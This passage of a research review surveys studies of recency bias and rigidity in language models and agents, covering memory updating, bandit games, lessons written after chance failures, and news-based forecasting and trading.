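| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Redirection worked better in Llama and Gemma, and the reminder worked better in Qwen and Mistral. Qwen2.5-14B hardly benefited from redirection, but it received a cruder version that used the same strength for every input. Both methods depend on a program that has already found the right answer, so for a direct question an application could return that answer itself. The experiment is more useful as evidence that attention controls which value the model reports.

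*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes SleepGate, a method inspired by the way sleep is thought to help the brain discard outdated memories. The model periodically checks its stored calculations for earlier tokens and flags entries that a later one seems to replace. A small network gives each entry a retention score, r, between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the entry's attention weight by r⁵ and then rescales all the weights to sum to one, so an entry with a score of 0.01 loses practically all its influence.

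Xie tested SleepGate on a model with only 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on artificial sequences. With SleepGate, accuracy was 99.5% when a key had 5 values, 97.0% with 10 and 16.5% with 30. Without it, the same model scored 8.0% even when the key had a single value and there was no older one to confuse it with. That model had evidently not learned the basic task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much SleepGate would help a competent model.

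### Keeping the current value in an external record

Another approach is to remove old values before the model sees them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on real facts that had changed, such as an athlete's team. Each question came with up to five statements from a stored record. One version of the record kept every statement, and the other overwrote old values with new ones. The first statement retrieved was the same in both versions and was nearly always the current one.

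| Model | All versions kept | Old versions overwritten | All kept, with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% |

Without dates, the model could not reliably identify the newest statement. Showing the year fixed most of the problem without deleting anything, but this relies on the dates being right.

When the dates were hidden, putting the newer of the two best matches first lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points compared with unsorted results. When Murshed reversed the list, so that the newest match came last, sorting raised accuracy by 13.9 points. This is what a recency bias would produce, since Qwen seems to have relied on whichever statement was nearest the question.

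Overwriting works only if the software recognises that two statements are about the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a system that matched full names found the current fact first for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. Letting a language model edit the record is also risky. With Qwen2.5-14B as the editor, one method deleted facts that the new statement didn't mention. Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marks old facts as invalid instead of deleting them, but its default search ignores the marks. Using the marks in searches raised the accuracy of answers from 59.3% to 89.3% and kept the history available.

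An agent can also keep its own notes, but these may lose the fact altogether. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested models on real conversations in which a fact changed. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions correctly with the full conversation in its context, and 77% when it could keep only 300 characters of notes. In one case, the notes no longer mentioned the person the question was about. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when conversations had about 48 sessions instead of two, and giving it 24 times as much space for notes did not help, although this test had only 25 questions. Training Qwen2.5-3B to keep its notes current raised its number of correct answers from 7 to 13 out of 78.

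## Repeated choices with feedback: bandits and decisions from experience

An agent that chooses between tools or suppliers usually sees only the results of its own choices, unlike someone forecasting a coin, who sees every flip whatever they predict. The agent may therefore never find out that it was wrong to abandon an option. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. The player has to balance exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best so far) against exploration (trying the others to learn more about them).

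### Measuring the pull of the last result

Two rates show how strongly the last result affects the next choice. Win-stay is the share of wins after which the player chooses the same arm again, and lose-shift is the share of losses after which the player switches. Both rates are 100% for a player who follows only the last result. A player who goes by each arm's average over a long game rarely switches after one loss, because a single result hardly changes the average.

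A low lose-shift rate can therefore be correct. Suppose one arm wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a player is 90% sure of having the better one. A loss is four times as likely on the worse arm, so one loss cuts the odds that the player has the better arm from 9:1 to 2.25:1. Staying is still right with 69% probability. A second loss in a row lowers this to 36%, so the player should then switch.

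Researchers also fit a learning rate, A, to a player's choices. After each result r, the estimated value V of the chosen arm becomes V + A(r − V). The old estimate keeps a weight of 1 − A, so a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9 for each new result from that arm. With a rate near 1, the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest result.

### Raw history and summaries

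Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The prompt included either a list of past rounds or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Some versions added a hint about the need to explore or asked the model to reason before answering.

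The researchers counted the games in which the player never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. Such a player can't recover, because it gets no more information about that button. The table covers games of 100 rounds, with ten games for each GPT-4 prompt and 1,000 for each algorithm. The greedy algorithm tries every button once and then always presses the one with the highest average payout. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each button and presses the one with the highest draw, so buttons with uncertain payout rates get more tries.

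| Player | Never pressed the best button in the second half | Presses of the button with the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw list | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, raw list and hint | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, summary | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and request to reason | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

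A summary rules out recency bias because it doesn't show which results came last. When GPT-4 was given each button's average, it almost always pressed the button with the highest one. This greedy strategy often fails in this game. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and another button gives one, the best button's average is zero and the other's can never fall that low, so a greedy player never presses the best button again. This alone happens in about 35% of games.

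GPT-4 explored and then settled on the best button only when the prompt combined the summary, the hint and reasoning, with a reminder to reason. No prompt produced this behavior in GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. To isolate the effect of the summary, the researchers kept the hint and the reasoning and ran 40 longer games with each type of history. GPT-4 neglected the best button in the second half of 12% of games with the raw list (about five games) and 3% with the summary (about one). This difference could be due to chance, and the median reward was higher with the raw list.

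### Following the last payoff

Exploration matters less if players also learn what the option they didn't choose would have paid. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave this feedback to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each played 100 rounds of one of four games with two options, A and B. Psychologists call such choices decisions from experience, because players learn the payoffs from results rather than from a description.

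In the first game, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points per round. People still chose B 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74–90% of the time, depending on the model and the format of the history. The second game reversed the signs, which made B slightly better than A. People chose B 28% of the time, and the models chose it 14–49% of the time. In both games, people and models acted as if the rare result was less likely than it was.

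The models and people reached these similar averages by responding differently to recent events. When B produced its 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided B in the next round, but the loss had almost no effect on their choices one round later. People showed two patterns that the models did not. They were least sensitive to the loss three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again. A surprise also made them more likely to switch in either direction. After the 10-point loss, 33% of those who had chosen B left it, compared with 22% after an ordinary gain, and 58% of those who had chosen A moved to B, compared with 48%.

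Horowitz and Plonsky also compared every choice with two simple rules. The first rule, choosing the option that paid more in the previous round, matched 78–91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. The second, choosing the option with the higher average so far, matched 51–67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's. They conclude that the models have a strong recency bias, even when every prompt lists the whole history.

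The match rates overstate the bias in some games. In the first game, B paid more than A in 90% of rounds, so a player who always chose B would match the last-payoff rule about 90% of the time without looking at the last payoff. The fourth game gives the clearest evidence of the bias. In each round, either B paid 9 and A nothing, or A paid 6 and B nothing, with equal probability. Always choosing B would match the last-payoff rule half the time, but the models matched it in 87–100% of their choices. Following that rule earns 3.75 points per round on average, while always choosing B earns 4.5.

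The models could also learn from averages when the choice was easy. In the third game, where B was never worse than A, Gemini chose B 96% of the time when each prompt repeated the full history.

### Staying put after losses

Newer models have shown nearly the opposite behaviour in bandits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two planets that sometimes yielded gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition and saw only the results of the planet it chose.

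With settings that minimise randomness, DeepSeek switched planets after 2% of losses, Gemini after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10% when one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Staying was mostly right, since the models had usually found the better planet. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models lost three rounds in four, but DeepSeek and Gemini still switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of these games, they chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. They nearly always started with the planet named first, and an early win could keep them there for the rest of the game. This didn't reduce their expected rewards, because the planets were equally good, but they couldn't have known that without trying both.

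The researchers explain this as slow learning combined with very decisive choices. Their fitted learning rates of 0.09 to 0.33 correspond to discount factors of 0.67 to 0.91, so on this account the models discount old results while rarely changing their choices. But the researchers capped the decisiveness parameter at 5, and nearly every estimate reached the cap. If a win counts as 1, a player at the cap would choose a planet valued at 0.25 over one valued at zero only 78% of the time, and so would switch far more often than the models did. The learning rates may be distorted, because the fit has no separate term for repeating the last choice.

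### Reversals

Sticking with one option earns less when the better option changes. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a game in which one planet paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds later swapped. In some stretches, both paid out 50% of the time. The odds changed once the player had chosen the target planet in 7 of the last 10 rounds, or after 16 rounds. The prompt included all past results and a warning that the better planet could change several times.

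The table shows results when the changes followed a fixed cycle. The third column gives the average number of rounds a player stayed with the previously better planet after a change. The researchers don't describe how closely the game people played matched the one the models played, so the figures for people are only a rough guide.

| Player | Lose-shift | Rounds on the old planet | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
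| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

A player who always switched after two losses in a row would take about three rounds to leave a planet that pays out 20% of the time, which is about as long as people took. Gemini and GPT-5.2 took more than twice as long, and DeepSeek took about seven times as long. Choosing at random would win 125 of the 250 rounds on average, and DeepSeek did much worse than that because it was so slow to switch. Doing much better than chance is hard, because the odds change soon after a player finds the better planet.

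When the changes came in random order, all three models stayed with the old planet longer but also won more rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models more rigid. But some of the added persistence was correct, because their measure counts every round spent on the planet that was better before, and under the random order that planet is better again a quarter of the time, after a stretch of equal odds.

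In the simpler of the researchers' two learning models, the fitted learning rates were much higher for people (0.94 for wins and 0.76 for losses) than for Gemini (about 0.25 for both) or GPT-5.2 (0.20 and 0.12). DeepSeek's rate for losses was 0.03. By this measure, only people relied mostly on the latest result. The researchers warn against taking the values literally, because a player who notices that the odds have changed can also have a high rate.

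### Copying the most frequent choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found another source of persistence in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They filled the context with random button presses and their payouts, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. They call this frequency bias, but the repeated button was also the latest one, so the test can't fully separate frequency from recency. Agents can similarly copy their own recent steps.

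The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time. It tended to choose the button with the best rewards so far, which is greedy but does respond to the rewards. In ordinary games with ten buttons and 50 rounds, it tried only 6.5 buttons on average, even when it reasoned before each choice.

### What separates overreaction from persistence

Differences in feedback may explain why some models chased the last payoff and others ignored losses. When a model sees both payoffs, it can tell which option would have been better in the last round and copy that answer. In the planet games, a model learns nothing about the other planet from a loss, so switching requires it to compare its estimates of both. One-letter answers can't explain the difference, because Horowitz and Plonsky and both planet studies all required them. But the models and prompts also differed, and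 none of these studies varied the feedback alone.

This pattern has exceptions. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) includes a bandit game in which GPT-4o kept repeating its choice after wins and switching after losses, and missed the overall pattern in the rewards. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter to models playing the same button game, and it ranged from forgetful to stubborn, so feedback can't be the only cause.

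### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents write lessons after each run and read them before the next, so a chance result can become lasting advice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 models in October 2026. Each of 256 invented tasks had two interchangeable tools with long records. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the worse in 50–70%.

In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then read the full record, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would call first.

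One more failure should make almost no difference, since it lowers the success rate of a tool with 180 successes in 200 runs from 90.0% to 89.6%. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the models chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, so they did not overreact to the failure itself. With the lesson, they chose it 11.6% of the time, although the lesson contained no new evidence about the tools. The lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded.

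Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and the model in the next session applied it to its first choice in a new run.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because in half the records a recent failure could have been a sign of a continuing fault. The lesson's effect in those records was 18 percentage points. It was about 4 points in the other half, which included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

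Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. Asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The second remedy changed two things, so the test doesn't show which helped. Neither remedy made much difference to Mistral Large 4.

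### Reasoning as a fix

Summaries are only a partial remedy. An average over the whole game hides a change in the odds, as with the coin that switched. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also point out that summaries barely shorten the history when there are many options and each has only a few results.

Reasoning before each choice can help even when the history stays in the prompt. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without reasoning in two games. In a stable game with two options, reasoning made models try uncertain options more often, in some cases as often as people did. In the other game, the average payoffs of four options drifted over 300 rounds. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' losses relative to the best available choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than standard bandit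 algorithms. But people still did best, and even the reasoning models rarely chose an option to reduce their uncertainty about it. Such exploration matters more when payoffs drift, because an option that was poor 50 rounds ago may have become the best.

What a model reasons about may matter too. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which asking models to estimate the expected payoffs first almost eliminated a different bias, a preference for options that looked good only relative to their alternatives. Reasoning doesn't guarantee flexibility. On an easier version of the reversal task in *Reflection-Bench*, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 61.3, below the 67.9 needed to rule out chance, while GPT-4o mini scored 74.0.

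### Training on bandits

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning and choices that led to high payouts. Before training, the models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. Training increased exploration and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action, although exploration remained below the ideal.

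Training for reward can also favour greedy play, which often earns high rewards in short games. In simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the greedy algorithm's median reward over 200 rounds was 0.60 on a rescaled measure, compared with 0.59 for Thompson sampling. Yet in 47% of its games, the greedy algorithm never chose the best button in the second half. Training based only on typical rewards would therefore not favour exploration. The drawback of greedy play would be easier to detect in longer games or in games where the options change.

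Supervised training on other players' choices has a related weakness. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a task with several reversals. When Centaur played a game with one reversal, on average it shifted only weakly away from the old option, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. A simple model of repetition predicted choices in this task reasonably well, so a trained model can score well on prediction without learning when to switch.

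### Telling a model when to switch

An explicit rule can work well if failures are reliable evidence of a change. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning during sessions of up to 90 turns. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a model that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25.

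GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. It still completed most tasks, because it usually called the working group along with others. Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo-V2.5 from 0.13 to 0.15.

The instruction amounts to win-stay, lose-shift. It suits this test because tools outside the working group always failed, so a failure was a reliable sign to switch. In Nakayashiki's tasks, even the better tool failed in 7–20% of runs, so the same instruction would make an agent abandon that tool after every chance failure.

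## Forecasting and trading on a stream of news

A forecaster who follows the news has to decide how far each new report should move the forecast. If a model's forecasts get worse after it reads new articles, recency bias is one possible cause. The articles may also cover only one side of the story, or repeat a single claim until it looks confirmed. Forecasts made without news can also look too good if the model saw the outcomes during training, which makes the news seem harmful by comparison.

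### Accuracy with and without news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) yes-or-no questions about 150 events from 2025. The questions came from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Each model answered once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table shows accuracy (%), first averaged over the four models and then for GPT-5 alone.

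| Subject | Average, no news | Average, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |
| All | 64 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

News improved forecasts in finance and sports but worsened them in technology and entertainment, so it made little difference overall. GPT-5 did at least as well with news as without it in every subject, so the losses came from the other three models. Each subject had 25 questions, so one question changes a model's score by 4 points.

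The paper also reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some of the scores are inconsistent with the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 has 88% accuracy on geopolitics and a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast on the right side of 50% scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the worst possible score at 88% accuracy is 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The scoring may have used confidence in the answer in place of the probability of "yes", so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

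### Three forecasts that changed

Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. The model's estimate of the probability was 34% without news and 54% with snippets about record highs and optimistic analysts. The index ended below 6,050. The researchers conclude that the latest headlines overrode a sound initial judgement.

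The model's printed reasoning suggests another explanation. Without news, the model had no information about the current level of the index, so it estimated the chance for several possible levels. It gave about 10% if the index was at 5,800 and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. The snippets showed that the index was close to 6,000, and the new forecast of 54% was within the range the model had given for that level. That range was probably too high, but the model had given it before reading any headlines. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of a rise of 0.8% or more over two days is about 29%.

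A second failure, which the researchers call rumour overweighting, occurs when a model treats speculation as fact. They asked a model whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. The paper's main text describes a switch from "no" to "yes" after the model read that such a rise was likely. But the log in the appendix shows "no" both times, with the chance of "yes" rising from 12% to 42%. The model had also read in the snippets that tariffs might already be as high as 145%, which is a good reason to raise the forecast.

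In the third failure, definition drift, the news changes how the model interprets the question. One question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the forecast fell from 58% to 35%. Applications did open in March. This was a search error, and articles about the trucking show would have had the same effect regardless of their age.

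All three examples compare news with no news. A test for recency bias would have to vary the age or the order of the articles, which Karkar and Chopra did not do.

### More articles, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied 500 questions with known outcomes, of which 15% resolved as "yes". Their system searched 17.4 million news articles for ones collected in the 60 days before the forecast date and summarised the most relevant. A small open model then made five forecasts, and the system took the median.

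| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news and base-rate reminder | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |
| Prediction market prices | – | 0.074 |

News made both models slightly better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't, so the articles contained useful information. But news also raised their forecasts, which were already too high. The average forecast rose from 20% when the system found no suitable article to 46% when it found three to five.

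Some of that rise could be justified, because journalists may write more about events that are likely to happen. Lu and Zhang therefore ran a placebo test, adding five invented articles per question that gave equal weight to both sides. Qwen's average forecast still rose by 3.6 percentage points, and its Brier score worsened from 0.250 to 0.272. The model seems to treat coverage of a possible event as evidence that it will happen. One-sided coverage or a preference for fresh articles can't explain the result, because the new articles favoured neither answer.

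Invented articles that supported "yes" had a much larger effect. One raised Qwen's forecast by 13 points on average, five by 22 and ten by 27. Labelling the publisher as a major news agency or an obscure website made practically no difference. The system wrote each article separately, from a different angle, so this doesn't cleanly test whether Qwen mistakes repetition for confirmation. Five genuine, independent reports would deserve more weight than one. To isolate repetition, an experiment would have to add copies of the same report.

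The base-rate reminder told Qwen that most such questions resolve as "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The version with the reminder undid roughly 70% of the damage to the Brier score, but Qwen still did better with no news at all. This version also used a stricter filter and at most five articles instead of ten, so it is unclear how much the reminder itself helped. The reminder also gave Qwen useful information about the test, in which 85% of the answers were "no". It could make forecasts worse on a set of questions that mostly resolve as "yes".

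### Better search and weak updates

Other studies found that news improves forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system that planned its own searches lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085, while the weakest search method did about as well as no search. *Hindcast* (2026) replayed past prediction markets and found that access to a news archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. The gains were largest for well-covered events. Access to the whole archive helped little more than access to a quarter of it, either because older articles added little or because the models used them poorly.

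*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested the forecasting model EF-8B on open-ended questions. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles retrieved for a question mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Questions whose answers are already in the news are probably easier, but the gap suggests that the model mostly chooses among the outcomes its articles mention. If the latest coverage leaves out the eventual outcome, the forecast will look like an overreaction to recent news.

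Models can also react too little to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared changes in models' forecasts with changes in the combined forecast of Metaculus users, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news items and small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' forecasts usually moved less than the users' combined forecast. Part of the shortfall comes from the design, because people had been following every development since the question opened, while the models saw one headline. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, so they could not express a change of two or three percentage points.

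In a second test from the same study, the researchers gave the models either the latest news item or all the items so far, in date order. A model that relied on the latest item would have done about equally well in both cases. For the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the share of changes that matched people's in direction (up, down or no change) fell from 33.6% with one item to 30.1% with all of them. The share fell similarly for the 7-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for the smallest. The older items therefore influenced the larger models and made their changes match people's less often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave every item equal weight or were distracted by the longer text.

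*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that articles from several years earlier often confused models, even when the prompt included the dates. Those models gave recent information too little weight.

### Last week's share prices

Tables of past returns allow a simpler test because they contain no rumours or repeated reports. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the last 12 weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by expected return in the coming week. They did this for 1,283 contests in which people had already ranked the same stocks.

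The researchers then estimated how strongly each past week influenced the ranking. For GPT-4o, the latest week counted more than ten times as much as the week before it, compared with about three times for people. Its discount factor between those two weeks, as defined for coin flips, was therefore below 0.1.

In the real data, stocks that had just risen tended to do slightly worse the next week, so the latest returns deserved some weight as a sign of reversal. GPT-4o weighted the latest week heavily but in the wrong direction, so the part of its ranking that came from past returns tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

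The pattern remained when the researchers supplied 24 weeks of data or showed price charts instead of numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results for monthly returns on the S&P 500. The researchers hid the stocks' names, so GPT-4o was probably not recalling particular outcomes. But the latest week always came last in the input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of date. Both models date from 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

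### Delaying an agent's decisions

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage two portfolios for 50 trading days in autumn 2025, one of US stocks and one of bets on ten Polymarket questions. Each day, the models read current prices and news and chose how to divide their money.

To test whether the decisions used fresh information, the researchers calculated what each portfolio would have earned if every decision had taken effect 1 to 16 days late. On Polymarket, delay lowered returns by about 2%. With stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%, while longer delays lowered them. Under the paper's formula, the delayed returns cover fewer days than the original ones, which could explain part of the difference. The calculations also ignore trading costs, which would lower returns more for portfolios that change often.

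If delay reduced returns, fresh information had some value, but the models may still have given it the wrong weight. An agent could overreact to every headline and still do better than one acting on last week's news. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money. A more direct test would move each portfolio only part of the way towards its new allocation. If these smaller moves earned more, the original ones were too large.

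Yu and colleagues describe one apparent overreaction. On 13 October, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 to betting on one. They had read that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, saw hope in the Gaza deal and that the United States was sharing intelligence to help Ukraine strike Russian energy targets. The price hardly moved, and they made no profit. Four days later, Zelensky visited the White House, the agents increased their bets, and the price rose. The researchers call the second decision better reasoned, but a single price movement is weak evidence of how well the agents reasoned in either case.

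### News that the market already knows

A trading agent can make money just by holding stocks while the market rises. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) separated this from skill in 91 runs of six models, covering the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Wang split each return into the part explained by exposure to the market and to groups such as growth stocks, and a remainder called alpha, which would include any skill in choosing stocks. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

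The study also shows how a backtest (a simulation on past data) can exaggerate the value of the latest news. A simple rule bought a stock after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news that came out that evening, and it earned 0.32% per trade. When it had to wait for the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

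Wang then tested how headlines affected the returns of two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Removing all headlines changed returns by −0.3 percentage points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Replacing each stock's headlines with another company's, as a placebo, changed them by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). The intervals are wide enough that a modest effect is still possible. The agents did use the news, citing it for 29% of their decisions, and those of the six models that traded actively preferred stocks with good news. But good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns.

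The agents' behaviour in the 2020 crash looks like an overreaction to recent losses. They cut the share of their money in stocks from 69% at the market's peak in February to 14% at its low in March, and had only 42% in stocks at the end of June, after much of the recovery. Agents that saw no headlines sold just as heavily, so headlines weren't the main cause. But reacting to recent prices isn't always a mistake. A simple trend-following rule also reacts to them, and it gained 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent.

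*Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the news was worth so little. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge how good or bad 27,556 news items were for the companies concerned. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.119 with the stocks' market-adjusted returns over the day of the event and the next, but 0.023 when returns were measured from the first trade after the item appeared. Of the earnings reports that the researchers could match to a company's official filing, 72% came out after the filing. Some items also described the price move, so the model could agree with the market just by reading about it.

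Other traders may therefore already know about news that is new to a model. An agent that buys on such news gives it too much weight, even if it reads the article correctly and has no bias towards recent information.

### Separating recency from other causes

The two tests described earlier for pairs of documents, changing their order and swapping their dates, would also work for news articles. Karkar and Chopra, Lu and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, and Wang used neither test, so their studies can show that news changed a forecast, but not that the newest article had too much influence because it was the newest.

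Lu, Zhang and Wang used placebo news, which separates the effect of an article's content from the effect of having any article at all. Placebo news tests recency only if the experiment also varies the placebo's age or position.

Several studies addressed the risk that models had learned the outcomes in training. Lu and Zhang used questions from after their models' training cutoffs. For the weeks after GPT-4.1 mini's release, when the model could not have known the outcomes, Feng and colleagues found almost the same correlation as before (0.115). Wang tested memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Seeing the companies' real names didn't improve its forecasts, but that much knowledge could still make a no-news condition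 look better than it should.

### Repairing the forecasts

Lu and Zhang also tried making a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any, and taking the median. This lowered Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The order of the articles couldn't affect the result, because each prompt contained at most one article and a median doesn't depend on order. The method removed only about a third of the harm done by the news, so article order caused at most about a third of that harm, unless reading the articles separately caused new errors.

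Feng and colleagues designed their system to avoid treating repeated news as confirmation. It groups similar stories and multiplies a group's weight by 1 + (ln w)/4, where w is the number of stories, so ten similar stories count about 1.6 times as much as one. The researchers did not measure the effect of this step alone.

An earlier forecast can anchor a model's response to fresh news. Yuan and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Kevin Murphy that keeps a written record of its beliefs and revises it as evidence arrives. In their own closest test, adding the current human forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve their small models. *AIA Forecaster* had better results with market prices, which lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103 without search and from 0.085 to 0.075 with it. A market price reflects much of the public news, so it provides information as well as an anchor.

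Explicit rules can limit the damage from bad forecasts without improving the forecasts. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, the portfolio's largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. The loss shrank because a smaller share of the money was in stocks, and the rule did not help the model choose better ones.

Training on resolved questions could teach a model how much weight to give news. Feng and colleagues tried something similar outside the language model, using a small statistical model that learned each week from past returns how much weight to give the language model's judgements about news, company accounts and the economy. Adding these judgements did not improve the statistical model's ranking of stocks for the following week. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because when they planted an artificial signal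 in the data, the statistical model recovered only 37% of it.

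## Long agent runs: fading goals and imitation of recent steps

Unlike a forecaster reading news that other people wrote, an agent partway through a long task mostly reads a record of its own work. That record can grow very long. The agent trained in *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) can make more than 300 tool calls on a single command-line task.

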